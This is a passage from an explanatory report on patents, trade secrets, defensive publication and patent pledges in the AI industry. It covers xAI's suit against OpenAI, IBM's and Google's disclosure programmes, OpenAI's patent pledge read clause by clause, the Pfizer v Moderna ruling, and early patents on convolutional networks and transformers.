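Firm A does better by filing, whatever B does. It gets −2 instead of −12 if B files, and 6 instead of 0 if B doesn't. The same is true of B, so both file, and both end up worse off than if neither had. They could agree not to file, but either could then gain 6 by breaking the agreement. Even a firm that would never sue first may want patents. If it thinks there is a probability p that the other firm will sue a rival without patents, then filing costs 2 and saves an expected 12p, so it should file whenever p is more than one in six.

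The threat of countersuits helps explain what firms choose to patent. A firm can only countersue over patents that its opponent visibly infringes, so a patent on a chat feature is a better deterrent than one on a training method. A patent on ordinary computing can be as useful as one on AI, which may be why Anthropic acquired patents on networking and software.

Firms pay heavily when deterrence fails. In 2011, at the height of the smartphone lawsuits, Google agreed to buy Motorola for about $12 billion, and analysts thought it mainly wanted the patents. Calvin and Leung suggest that Apple might have held back if Google had owned them earlier. They also write that Apple and Google each spent more on patent litigation that year than on research and development, but the *New York Times* report behind the comparison included the cost of buying patents. Keeping patents is cheaper, since at 2020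 rates a large company paid $12,600 in fees to keep one US patent in force for its full term.

The threat of a countersuit does not deter a non-practising entity, a patent owner that does not make or sell the invention, because such an owner has no products to sue over. Bloomberg Law reports that patent offices granted more than 32,000 patents in the main machine-learning class in 2025, while owners filed only 53 suits in US district courts over patents in that class. The small number of suits is not good evidence that deterrence works, because suits would also be rare if owners failed to detect infringement, doubted that their patents were valid or had not sued yet. Cohen expects suits to increase over the next several years, as they did after smartphones came onto the market.

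### How secrets get out

A secret is worth less if the people who know it can take it to a competitor, and trade secret suits between AI labs have so far done little to prevent that. The most important is xAI's suit against OpenAI. xAI says eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, xAI accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code before they left, and accused OpenAI of inducing them to do it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described its former employees' conduct but not OpenAI's.

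xAI had earlier won a court order keeping Li from working at OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he had deleted its information. OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. This weakened xAI's case because Li never worked at OpenAI, so xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used what he took.

xAI tried again with a complaint about a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted the secrets of Grok 4. Lin dismissed this version in June 2026 and did not allow another, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Lin reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. xAI has appealed, and MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*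 (2026) reports its argument that the ruling gives bad actors a way to evade liability. xAI is also suing Li, who denies wrongdoing.

The law in California, where many AI labs have their offices, favours employees who change jobs. Courts in some other states let a firm argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job. California courts reject that argument and generally do not enforce agreements that stop people working for competitors. The former employer has to show that the new employer acquired, disclosed or used a secret, not just that the employee knows it.

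Proving that a rival used a trade secret is as hard as detecting infringement of a patent on a training method. Beck Reed Riden points to *WeRide v. Huang* (2019) as a possible model for such proof. WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused former executives of copying its code for a competitor called AllRide. Its expert testified that AllRide could not have developed the skills its cars displayed only ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. AllRide also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof. The court granted a preliminary injunction. An AI lab would find such evidence harder to gather, because many labs release new capabilities so often that a sudden improvement is not suspicious.

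Apple and OpenAI are fighting a similar case over hardware. Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees in July 2026, and OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), OpenAI alleges that Apple obtained OpenAI's device plans through a man it rehired after he had spent six months there. Both companies deny the accusations against them. OpenAI says 400 people have joined it from Apple. Even if none of them took a document, they brought their general skill and experience.

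Rivals may be able to match a capability without learning the secret behind it. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, the reasoning model it released in September 2024, but four months later DeepSeek described a method with comparable results. Rivals can also copy a capability by training their own model on another model's answers. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* cites Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Reverse engineering is normally lawful, but a court might decide that using fraudulent accounts to do it is not.

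Regulators have also begun to require some disclosure. A California law makes developers of generative AI publish documentation about their training data, and Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, report that a court refused xAI's request to block it while xAI's challenge continued. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare summaries of their training data. *AI IP Year in Review* predicts that such rules will push firms towards patenting what they can no longer keep secret. The pressure is greatest for data, because a developer can publish a summary of its training data and still keep secret how it trained the model on it.

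## How does defensive publication work, and what does it do in AI?

If a lab keeps a training method secret, another firm may patent it. The lab can remove that risk by publishing the method first, but the method is then no longer secret.

### How a publication blocks a patent

Suppose a lab posts a paper on 1 March 2027 about a training method with three steps: sort the data by difficulty, train the model on the easiest examples first, and lower the learning rate by a stated formula. On 1 June, a rival that developed the same method independently applies for a patent on those steps. The paper is prior art because it became public first, so the examiner compares the rival's claim with it.

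A single document defeats a claim for lack of novelty only if it contains every element of the claim and is enabling, meaning that a person with ordinary skill could carry out the invention from it without undue experimentation. Under the USPTO's guidance to examiners, *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required* (2024), this test is easier to pass than it sounds. A document can count even if the lab never showed that the method works, and skilled readers may fill gaps from their own knowledge. Examiners may also presume that a document is enabling, and the applicant then has to show that it isn't, unless the gap is obvious from the document itself.

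If the rival also claims a fourth step, such as a test for when to move on to harder examples, the paper no longer contains every element of the claim. The examiner can still reject the claim as obvious by combining the paper with an older one that describes such a test, if a skilled person would have had a reason to combine them. In judging obviousness, the examiner can use what a document discloses even if it is too vague to be enabling.

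A document that shows only the result of an invention usually does little to block patents. In 1962 a US court held that colour photographs in catalogues did not prevent a patent on new roses, because growers could not reproduce a rose from its picture. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave the model's test scores but not its training method, so it would do little to stop another firm from patenting that method. To block patents on a method, a lab has to describe it well enough for its rivals to use it, so publishing it both removes a legal barrier and spreads the knowledge.

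A publication can still block patents without spreading knowledge, because a document counts as prior art if interested readers could have found it, even if none did. The law professor Gideon Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, cites a US ruling that a doctoral thesis in a German library counted as prior art because the library had indexed it. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, note that a firm can use such "quiet" disclosures to block a rival without alerting it. They add that a firm might publish just enough to block other patent applications and keep the rest secret. The lab in the example could publish its three steps but withhold the settings that took it months to find.

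### Where firms publish

IBM ran the best-known programme. From 1958 to 1998 it published short descriptions of inventions it had decided not to patent in its *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*. US examiners kept copies in their libraries and gave the journal its own abbreviation for citations, according to BlueIron IP's *How are IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletins used in patent examination?* IBM kept publishing inventions after the journal closed. In 2009 it planned to release about 3,000, which it said was 50% more than in any earlier year (IT Jungle, 2009). IBM argued that publication protected inventors from accusations of infringement and gave patent offices material for narrowing other people's applications. Many of the inventions concerned open-source software and ways of making programs work together, areas in which IBM itself wanted few patents.

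Google's equivalent is the Technical Disclosure Commons, a website where any company or individual can post a description of an invention to stop others from patenting it. Google's Laura Sheridan says such a site needs little more than a reliable date and accessible documents. The site has struggled to compete with larger archives and needs more uploads, according to a 2024 *Wired* article quoted in beSpacific's *This Tiny Website Is Google’s First Line of Defense*. Firms can also pay a service such as IP.com or Research Disclosure to publish their disclosures. These services claim to send what they publish to patent offices around the world, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

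These outlets are cheap compared with a US patent, which cost more than $50,000 on average in 2022, by one estimate, not counting enforcement. But an examiner can only use a document they find, and a short note in an obscure archive is easier to miss than a well-known paper.

AI researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a free public website that records the date of each version. A paper there has the same legal effect as a note in IBM's bulletin, even if it wasn't meant to block patents. Most were probably published for other reasons. *The field factor*, a 2026 paper on research by companies, lists several, including attracting scientists, building a reputation and gaining access to outside knowledge. Nothing suggests that OpenAI published its papers on scaling and human feedback to block patents.

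A paper blocks only patents that would cover what it discloses or obvious variations on it, so a rival can still patent a non-obvious improvement to the method. A lab also cannot safely keep a method secret and wait to publish until a rival tries to patent it, because the rival's application will normally still be confidential and a paper that appears after the filing date is too late.

### Publishing to stop a rival's patent

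Parchomovsky argued that a firm can gain by publishing an invention even when it would have preferred to patent it. Suppose firm A has designed a chip that is 10% faster than the best one on sale, which is enough of an advance for a patent. Firm B's design is only 5% faster, which is not enough. If B publishes its design before A has secured its claim to the invention, A's chip becomes only a small step beyond the prior art and may no longer qualify for a patent. B could then still compete with A, though it would have no patent of its own.

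He tested the idea with a race between two firms. Each pays $1 for a first round of research and can pay another $1 for a second. A round produces either a small advance, worth 1 point, or a large one, worth 4. A patent requires 6 points more than the prior art, so a firm needs two large advances. The patent is worth $20 to its owner and leaves the other firm with nothing. If a firm blocks the patent by publishing, both can sell the product and each earns $8. In each round, the stronger firm has a two-in-three chance of a large advance and the weaker firm has a one-in-two chance. Each firm sees the other's result after the first round. If both end up with two large advances, they have equal chances of getting the patent.

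Suppose the stronger firm scores 4 in the first round and the weaker firm scores 1. The weaker firm can now reach at most 5, which is too low for a patent, so it would give up if it could not publish. If it reaches 5 and publishes, a total of 8 for the stronger firm would be only 3 points above the new prior art, too few for a patent. The stronger firm reaches 8 with probability 2/3 and the weaker firm reaches 5 with probability 1/2, so the weaker firm has a 1/3 chance of sharing the market. That chance is worth an expected $2.67 and costs a further $1 of research, so the weaker firm pays for the second round solely to block the patent.

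Working through every combination of results gives these averages:

| | Firms cannot publish | Firms can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a firm gets a patent | 58% | 25% |
| Chance that a firm blocks a patent by publishing | 0% | 33% |
| Total research spending | $3.17 | $3.67 |
| Stronger firm's expected profit | $6.11 | $4.17 |
| Weaker firm's expected profit | $2.39 | $2.50 |

The public learns of an invention 58% of the time whether or not the firms can publish. When they can, more than half of those inventions are free for anyone to use. The stronger firm loses almost a third of its expected profit, so over time it might invest less. The result depends on the $8. Parchomovsky acknowledges that the true figure may be much lower, because publication lets every other firm in the market use the invention too. If it fell below $3, the weaker firm in the example would give up after the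 first round. This is a serious limitation in AI, where many labs could use a published method.

Lichtman and colleagues doubted that the strategy would often work under the US law of the time. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to file. An inventor who had recorded a complete idea of the invention before a rival published could usually disregard the rival's paper by filing within a year of its publication. The rival therefore had to publish early, when it might still win the patent itself. Since March 2013 the patent has gone to the first inventor to file, and a rival's paper generally counts against the application if it appears before the filing date. This change removed most of their objection.

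Lichtman and colleagues made another argument that still applies. A firm that can spoil a patent by publishing can instead threaten to publish and ask for a cheap licence. Both firms would be better off than if it published, because the patent would survive and they could divide its value. Parchomovsky thought such deals would be rare because the leading firm could not tell real threats from bluffs. Lichtman and colleagues replied that the trailing firm need only show the leader its finished article, since it was going to publish anyway. If they are right, some defensive publications never appear, and firms outside the deal need a licence for a method they could otherwise have used freely.

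A leader may also publish to show trailing firms how far ahead it is and to reduce what they could still patent, which may persuade them to drop out of the race. Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000), in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race*, likewise argue that firms can gain from disclosing research even when they intend to patent it.

### What happened when US law changed

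The 2013 change let researchers test the theory, because it gave trailing firms more time to publish before a leader's filing date. In *Strategic Scientific Disclosure*, Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2025) compared what listed US companies published in 2008–2010 and in 2013–2015. They counted a company as trailing in a technology if that technology made up an unusually small share of its patents compared with other firms in the field. IBM, for example, trailed in aircraft, which accounted for 0.004% of its patents, compared with 9.4% of Boeing's.

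After the change, companies filed fewer patents in the fields where they trailed. They also published 2.5% more papers there relative to their other fields, according to the 2024 working paper. The effect was larger where inventors often moved between firms, which makes it easier to know who is ahead, and where experienced patent lawyers were scarce. The effect disappeared when the researchers assigned the trailing fields at random, which suggests that it was not just a general rise in publishing by these companies.

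The effect is small, though, since a company that published 40 papers a year in such a field would have added one. Valentine and colleagues also found that examiners rejected more of the other firms' applications in those fields for lack of novelty or obviousness, and concluded that the strategy worked at least in part. That conclusion is less secure, because they did not trace the rejections to the trailing firms' papers. The same law also widened the prior art that examiners could cite, which may have affected some fields more than others.

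The study covers all industries and ends in 2015, before the large labs began to compete over language models. Stopping rivals from getting patents is probably a weaker motive for publishing training methods in AI, because the leading labs seldom try to patent them. Meta and DeepSeek had little reason to fear that OpenAI would patent the training methods they described in their papers. The theory fits product features better, since OpenAI does patent those.

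### Can AI block patents by publishing in bulk?

One paper can block a patent, so software that writes millions of papers might block many patents. The artist and engineer Alexander Reben tried this in 2016 with his project All Prior Art. His software recombined phrases from US patents and applications and posted the results online to try to make the ideas in them unpatentable. The company Cloem generates variants of patent claims, which its customers could publish for the same purpose.

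The wording of the US novelty rule does not require a human author. The test is whether an invention was described in a printed publication or otherwise available to the public, and Thomas (2025) writes in *The Scope of the Prior Art* that US law now defines prior art more broadly than ever. Enablement is a harder condition for Reben's texts to meet, because a skilled reader could carry out very few methods from shuffled phrases. Listing every version of a method is also impractical. A training method with 20 design choices and five options for each has about 95 trillion versions, and a program that published a million a day would need some 260,000 years to list them. A firm could not avoid this problem by writing that any of the options may be combined, because such a general statement does not usually anticipate one specific combination.

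A current language model can do much better than Reben's software if it has a specific target. A lab could give it a rival's published patent application and ask for a thousand likely improvements, each with working code, and many of those descriptions would be enabling. A Federal Circuit ruling on gene editing, *Agilent v. Synthego* (2025), helps anyone who publishes this way. The court held that an earlier document listing many possible modifications could invalidate patents on some of them, because it only had to enable the ones those patents claimed.

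Publishers of bulk text would still have to make it accessible. A description among millions of others may be technically public but too hard to find, and the software company Solve Intelligence's *AI-Generated Prior Art* suggests that the standard of accessibility may need to change for machine-written text. The article adds that better search tools could solve this problem by finding these documents quickly. The US patent office has already begun to use such tools. In a pilot that started in October 2025, it sends applicants the results of an AI search for prior art before examination, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026).

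In April 2024 the USPTO asked the public whether prior art must have a human author, whether examiners should presume that machine-written text is enabling, and whether the volume of such text could one day become an undue barrier to patents. It has not settled these questions in its main guidance on AI since then. The *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) covers only who counts as an inventor, and the changes that followed *Desjardins* concern eligibility. As of March 2026, the examiners' instructions on enablement made no exception for machine-written text.

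An examiner who finds a relevant machine-written page may presume it is enabling and leave the applicant to prove otherwise. A publisher can generate another page for a few cents, while a patent lawyer may need hours to rebut one. If such pages became common, patents on AI methods would be harder to get, but engineers would learn little from text that almost nobody reads. Some firms that now patent their methods might then keep them secret.

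## What do patent pledges promise, and are they binding?

A firm that makes a patent pledge keeps the patent, unlike a firm that publishes an invention to block patents on it. The pledge's value to other developers therefore depends on its conditions and on whether a court would enforce it.

### Pledges by a single owner

Google announced its pledge in *Taking a stand on open source and patents* (March 2013), in response to growing patent attacks on open platforms. The pledge first covered patents on MapReduce, a method of processing large amounts of data on many computers at once. Google later expanded it to 245 patents, according to Linux Today's *Google Adds 152 Patents To Its Non-Assertion Pledge*.

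In its *Open Patent Non-Assertion Pledge*, Google promises not to sue anyone for developing, distributing or using free or open-source software that infringes the listed patents. The pledge also covers companies that combine this software with their own code for internal use, but not companies that sell proprietary products that infringe the same patents. The software's licence must meet one of the standard definitions of free or open-source software, which do not allow limits on how the software is used. Meta's Llama models would probably fall outside the pledge, because their licence forbids some uses.

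Google intends the pledge to be legally binding and irrevocable, except under a defensive termination clause. The clause lets Google end the pledge for anyone who brings a patent suit against Google, or against someone else over a Google product, and for anyone with a direct financial interest in such a suit. Google may then treat that party as if the pledge had never applied, so it could sue over past as well as future use. Google also promises to make any buyer of the patents agree in writing to keep the pledge.

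In June 2014 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced in *All Our Patent Are Belong To You* that the company would not sue anyone who wanted to use its technology "in good faith". Tesla later defined the phrase, according to a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq. A firm loses the protection if it asserts any intellectual property right against Tesla, asserts a patent against anyone over electric-vehicle technology, challenges a Tesla patent, or sells a "knock-off" of a Tesla product. Even if Tesla copied the firm's source code line for line, the firm would have to give up the pledge's protection to sue.

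Tesla has used these conditions in court. *Patent Pledge and Technological Innovation* (Wang, 2025) describes Tesla's 2023 suit against Cap-XX, an Australian supercapacitor maker. Tesla argued that Cap-XX had broken the good-faith condition by suing Maxwell Technologies over patents in 2019, shortly after Tesla bought Maxwell.

### Patent clauses in open licences

Developers who release software often put a patent promise in the licence itself. The best-known example is the Apache License 2.0, under which every contributor gives all users a free, permanent licence to the contributor's patents that the contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues anyone, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses the patent licence for that software.

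Facebook's React clause went further. It ended the patent licence of any user who sued Facebook over any patent, even one unrelated to React. After developers protested, Facebook dropped the clause in September 2017 and moved React to the MIT licence, a permissive licence that does not mention patents. The change also removed developers' express permission to use Facebook's patents, so they now have to argue that the permission to "use" and "sell" the software implies a patent licence.

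AI developers have released models under all of these kinds of terms. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache licence in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same with its gpt-oss models that August. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3 covers Meta's intellectual property in the model, and ends if the user sues anyone claiming that Llama or its output infringes the user's rights. Those rights include copyright as well as patents, so an author who uses Llama and sues Meta for training it on books risks losing the right to use the model.

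A licence of this kind covers only what the developer has released. The Apache licence on gpt-oss permits a firm to use any OpenAI patents needed to run the model, but it does not cover building a copy of Canvas or using OpenAI's patented methods to train a different model. For those, the firm has only OpenAI's general pledge.

### Mutual schemes

Other firms exchange promises, and *Hacking the Patent System* (Belcher and Casey, 2016) lists the three main arrangements. In the LOT Network, which Google helped to start in 2014, if a member's patent passes to a non-practising entity, all the other members receive a licence to it. Members may still sue each other. Members of the Open Invention Network give each other free licences to their patents that cover Linux and related open-source software. A firm that adopts the Defensive Patent License offers to license its whole patent portfolio to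 every other firm that does the same.

By late 2017, LOT had attracted 180 members and more than 180,000 patents, while the Defensive Patent License, launched in the same year as LOT, had few users. This is probably because a firm that joins LOT gives up nothing unless it wants to sell patents to a non-practising entity, whereas a firm that adopts the Defensive Patent License can no longer be the first to sue another participant over patents.

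The main AI developers in these schemes are the older technology companies. Facebook joined the Open Invention Network in 2011, and Microsoft joined both that network and LOT in 2018. OpenAI's statement on patents does not commit the company to any of the three schemes.

The mutual schemes deal with a weakness of one-sided promises, which is that an owner may change its strategy, go bankrupt or sell its patents to someone who ignores the promise. *Protecting Open Innovation* (Schultz and Urban, 2012), the paper that proposed the Defensive Patent License, describes this weakness. When the web-services firm Commerce One went bankrupt, 39 patents on basic web protocols went to auction, and Silicon Valley companies feared that a patent troll would buy them.

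### OpenAI's pledge, clause by clause

OpenAI published its pledge on 11 October 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) reports. The version dated February 2025, *Our approach to patents* (OpenAI, 2025), makes the promise in the same words. Before the promise, OpenAI expresses support for other people's use and development of AI models. That statement gives nobody permission to use OpenAI's patents, but a court might use it to interpret the promise.

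OpenAI promises "to only use our patents defensively" but does not define "defensively". Patent lawyers usually take it to mean countersuing, but a company could also claim to be defending itself when it sues a rival for copying its product. The promise seems to cover every patent OpenAI owns, whereas Google's covers only the patents on a list. If OpenAI sells a patent, it is no longer one of "our patents", and OpenAI does not promise to hold the buyer to the pledge.

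OpenAI's promise holds only "so long as a party does not threaten or assert a claim", start a proceeding, or help someone else bring a claim against OpenAI. The condition is not limited to patent claims, so a newspaper that sued OpenAI for copyright infringement could lose the protection for its own chatbot. A start-up that asked the patent office to cancel an OpenAI patent would probably lose it too.

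Finally, the party must not "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The law firm MBHB, in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), argues that this condition could cover competing with OpenAI, criticising it, or giving poor answers to customers it shares with OpenAI. Patent suits are expensive, so companies generally sue only firms that hurt their finances or reputation. If "harm" includes lost sales, the promise excludes almost everyone OpenAI might want to sue.

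The clause could also be read more narrowly, as covering conduct such as attacks on OpenAI's systems or fraud against its users. OpenAI's support for other people's development of AI models would mean little if the company treated ordinary competition as harm. Courts also often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, which here are all hostile legal acts. But a start-up might not learn which reading was right until OpenAI had sued it.

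| Promise | Patents covered | What ends it | Does it bind a buyer of the patents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2013 | A published list | Patent suits against Google or over its products | Yes, by written agreement |
| Tesla, 2014 | All Tesla's patents, with minor exceptions | Any intellectual property claim against Tesla, and the other breaches of "good faith" | Yes |
| Apache License 2.0 | Those that a contributor's code would infringe | A patent suit over the same software | Generally yes, since buyers take patents subject to existing licences |
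| OpenAI, 2024 | "Our patents" | Any claim or threat, helping with one, or "harm" | Not stated |

MBHB adds that OpenAI gave up little, since it had only 11 granted US patents at the time. Law professor Shubha Ghosh points out in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge* that, despite the pledge, OpenAI can still sue under copyright, trade secret and contract law.

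Even a weak pledge can reassure a small developer. Large firms protect themselves by trading licences, but a start-up usually has few patents to trade and cannot afford a long lawsuit. Ghosh says that OpenAI would lose credibility if it broke its word. Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016), in *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, argue similarly that in open-source software, a firm that pledges some patents and then enforces others damages its standing with the programmers it depends on. They add that one firm's pledge may encourage other firms to pledge. This reasoning is much more reassuring for developers who build on OpenAI's services, because OpenAI wants their business, than for direct competitors.

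### Will a court enforce a pledge?

People who rely on a pledge have several legal arguments if the patent owner sues them. They can argue that the pledge was an offer they accepted, forming a contract. In some countries they can argue estoppel, a rule that stops someone from going back on a statement that another person has reasonably relied on, if doing so would harm that person. They can argue that the owner's words and conduct amounted to an implied licence. In a US court they might also claim that the owner waived the right to sue, meaning it gave up that right deliberately and for good.

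A British judge considered most of these arguments in *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (High Court of Justice, 2024). In October 2020 Moderna had announced that, while the pandemic continued, it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against makers of vaccines intended to combat it. In March 2022 it limited the promise to vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries. That September it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, which replied that the pledge protected them until May 2023, when the World Health Organization declared the emergency over.

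Mr Justice Richards decided that the pledge protected Pfizer and BioNTech at first. A patent owner's only right is to stop others from using the invention, so a promise not to enforce the patent is in effect consent to use it. Pfizer and BioNTech had this consent even though they believed they were not using Moderna's technology, because Moderna had made its promise to anyone making COVID vaccines. But consent can be withdrawn, and Moderna withdrew it on 7 March 2022 without having to give notice. In August 2025 Pfizer and BioNTech lost a separate appeal over whether Moderna's patent was valid. Moderna can therefore claim damages on sales after March 2022, according to Reuters' *Pfizer, BioNTech lose UK appeal to overturn Moderna's COVID vaccine patent win* (2025).

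Pfizer and BioNTech could have kept the protection for longer if the pledge had created a contract. The judge found no offer, because Moderna had attached the warning, standard in US companies' press releases, that statements about the future are neither promises nor guarantees. He also found no acceptance, because Pfizer and BioNTech had agreed to supply the British government in July 2020, three months before the pledge, and would have made the vaccine anyway.

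Pfizer and BioNTech dropped their estoppel and implied licence arguments before the trial. The expert witnesses on US law agreed that both require reliance, and the companies admitted that they had not relied on the pledge. The judge rejected their waiver argument, reasoning that a temporary promise not to sue does not surrender a right permanently. He acknowledged that no US court had decided that point, and his view of US law does not bind American judges.

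In *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, the law professor Jorge Contreras (2024) welcomes the finding that a pledge can have legal force but criticises the weight the judge gave to the standard warning. Companies add this warning to guard against suits by disappointed shareholders, and it almost certainly played no part in Moderna's thinking about patents. Contreras warns that letting owners withdraw pledges at will could disrupt industries from telecommunications to agriculture. He also thinks reliance is easier to prove than the case suggests, since Pfizer would have set a different price if it had expected to pay a royalty.

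His criticism of the warning removes only part of the problem for people who rely on pledges. The judge held that ordinary consent can be withdrawn in any case, so even without the warning Pfizer and BioNTech would have needed a contract, and they would have failed to show that they had accepted one. *Biting the Hand That Feeds You*, a 2016 student article on Tesla's pledge, likewise concludes that the pledge is probably not an enforceable contract, but it urges courts to treat it as one and to count any behaviour other than suing Tesla for infringement as good faith.

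Lenarczyk and Aboy (2025), in *OpenAI's patent pledge*, apply the Moderna ruling to OpenAI and conclude that the pledge's broad conditions on behaviour and lack of any stated duration make it harder to enforce and to rely on. Because the pledge states no duration, a developer could argue that OpenAI gave up the right to sue for the life of its patents, but OpenAI could answer that it never promised to keep the pledge for any length of time. OpenAI's statement has no warning like Moderna's, which makes it easier to treat as an offer. Moderna's pledge was a defence for 17 months in Britain, so MBHB goes too far, at least there, in saying that a statement like OpenAI's would be no defence to an infringement claim.

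Suppose a start-up in London reads OpenAI's pledge in January 2027 and decides to use a method on which OpenAI holds a UK patent. Its engineers record that they relied on the pledge instead of spending £200,000 to design around the patent. OpenAI withdraws the pledge in January 2029 and sues. If the court follows the Moderna ruling, the start-up owes nothing for the first two years, provided it kept the pledge's conditions. After that it needs a licence, unless it can show a contract or persuade the court that its reliance makes the withdrawal unfair. Its written record gives it evidence of reliance that Pfizer and BioNTech did not have, though OpenAI could reply that nobody should have relied on a promise with such vague exceptions. The start-up would be safer if it asked OpenAI for a written licence in 2027. Mr Justice Richards thought Moderna's pledge was useful mainly because it showed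 manufacturers that they could expect a favourable answer if they asked for a licence.

Google's pledge would be harder to withdraw than OpenAI's, since Google declares it irrevocable and meant to bind the company. A developer who relied on Google's pledge would therefore have a stronger contract or estoppel argument.

### Do pledges change what other firms do?

The best evidence that a pledge can help small firms comes from IBM. In March 2003 the SCO Group sued IBM for $1 billion, claiming that IBM had copied SCO's code into Linux, the open-source operating system. IBM promised in August 2004 not to assert its patents against the core of Linux, and in 2005 it made a large set of patents free for open-source developers to use. IBM sold Linux servers and consulting, so it stood to gain from wider use of Linux.

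Wen and colleagues counted the patent claims IBM had pledged in each software market and used press releases to track how many new open-source products American start-ups launched there over time. A 10% increase in pledged claims was associated with a 1% to 3% increase in the rate at which start-ups entered the market, which is less than one extra launch a year in a market with 20. The increase was 4.0% to 5.5% in markets where products build most heavily on earlier inventions (the 90th percentile) and 0.6% to 1.3% where they do so least (the 10th). The increase was also larger in markets where a few firms owned most of the patents.

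Two checks make it less likely that the effect arose simply because IBM pledged patents in markets that were about to grow. The effect did not appear before SCO's lawsuit, and start-ups did not launch more proprietary products, which the pledge did not cover. But IBM also fought SCO in court during these years, and Wen and colleagues do not try to separate the pledge's effect from that of IBM's other support for open source.

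IBM, Nokia, Sony and Pitney Bowes started the Eco-Patent Commons in 2008 to make patents on environmental technology free to use, and 13 firms eventually pledged 248 patents covering 94 inventions. The pledge was irrevocable except under a defensive termination clause, which made it firmer than OpenAI's. But Wang reports that Contreras and colleagues found the commons did not stimulate more innovation.

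They compared each pledged patent with similar patents from the same office, year and technical class, and counted how often later patents cited them up to 2016. The pledged patents attracted fewer citations than the others before they entered the commons, and the pledge did not change that. They also asked the inventors of the citing patents whether free access had influenced them. None of those who replied had known the patent was in the commons. By July 2017, 38% of the original filings had lapsed because the owners stopped paying the fees. People from the participating companies said the commons gave them no information about whether anyone used the inventions. Users got little help beyond the patent documents.

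The two cases differ more in what the firms pledged and why than in how strong the promise was. IBM pledged patents in markets where start-ups feared lawsuits, and it had a business that would profit if those start-ups entered. Companies in the Eco-Patent Commons mostly pledged patents that were not central to their business, and potential users did not know about the offer.

Wang compared patents before and after Tesla's 2014 pledge and found that inventions citing Tesla's patents became more similar to Tesla's technology. The number of inventions by other firms that built on those patents did not rise significantly, and Wang thinks this may be because of the good-faith condition. Tesla's own patenting rose by more than 130% without a matching increase in new inventions, which suggests that it was protecting the same inventions in more countries. The study covers one company during a period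 of rapid growth in electric cars, so it is hard to tell how much of this the pledge caused.

In *Do patent pledges accelerate innovation?*, De Rassenfosse and Palangkaraya (2023) examined 1,213 US patents that firms pledged between 2005 and 2017. According to Wang, they found that pledges led to more follow-on inventions and that the effect was stronger for pledges with fewer restrictions. This suggests that OpenAI's pledge should do less to spread its methods than the Apache licence on its open models.

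Most of these studies measure diffusion by counting patents that cite earlier patents. This is a poor measure for AI, because a developer can adopt a method and release a model that uses it without ever filing a patent. The IBM study avoids this problem by counting products, but its result may not apply to a pledge like OpenAI's, which does nothing to spread the methods the firm keeps secret.

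## Did patents slow the spread of key neural network designs?

Owners have rarely enforced patents on the best-known machine learning techniques, and most of these techniques spread widely while the patents were in force. Two clear signs of delay are that Yann LeCun stopped working on his own network design for about six years, and that a free software library kept a patented method out of its main code until the patent expired.

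The table lists the first US patent on each of five techniques. SIFT, an image-matching method, is not a neural network, but it shows most clearly how a patent affects free software.

| Technique | US patent | Owner | Filed | Expiry | Known lawsuits by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 5,067,164 | AT&T, later NCR | November 1989 | 2009 at the latest | None |
| SIFT | 6,711,293 | University of British Columbia | March 2000 | March 2020 | None |
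| Dropout | 9,406,017 | Google | August 2013 | 2033 or later | None |
| Transformer | 10,452,978 | Google | June 2018 | May 2038 (20 years from the international application it continues) | None |
| Continuous batching | 11,442,775 | FriendliAI | December 2021 | December 2041 | Hugging Face, 2023 |

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network recognises an image by sliding small filters across it. Each filter uses the same weights everywhere, so the network has far fewer weights to learn than one with separate weights for each part of the image. AT&T's Bell Labs applied for a patent on such a network for reading characters, and AI Archaeology's *Bell Labs Filed a Patent in 1989 That Described Weight Sharing* traces the shared weights of modern networks back to it. LeCun, one of the four inventors, wrote in a Twitter thread, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell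 Labs*, that there were two patents. He says one covered networks whose filters skip positions as they move, and the other covered networks with separate layers that pool neighbouring results.

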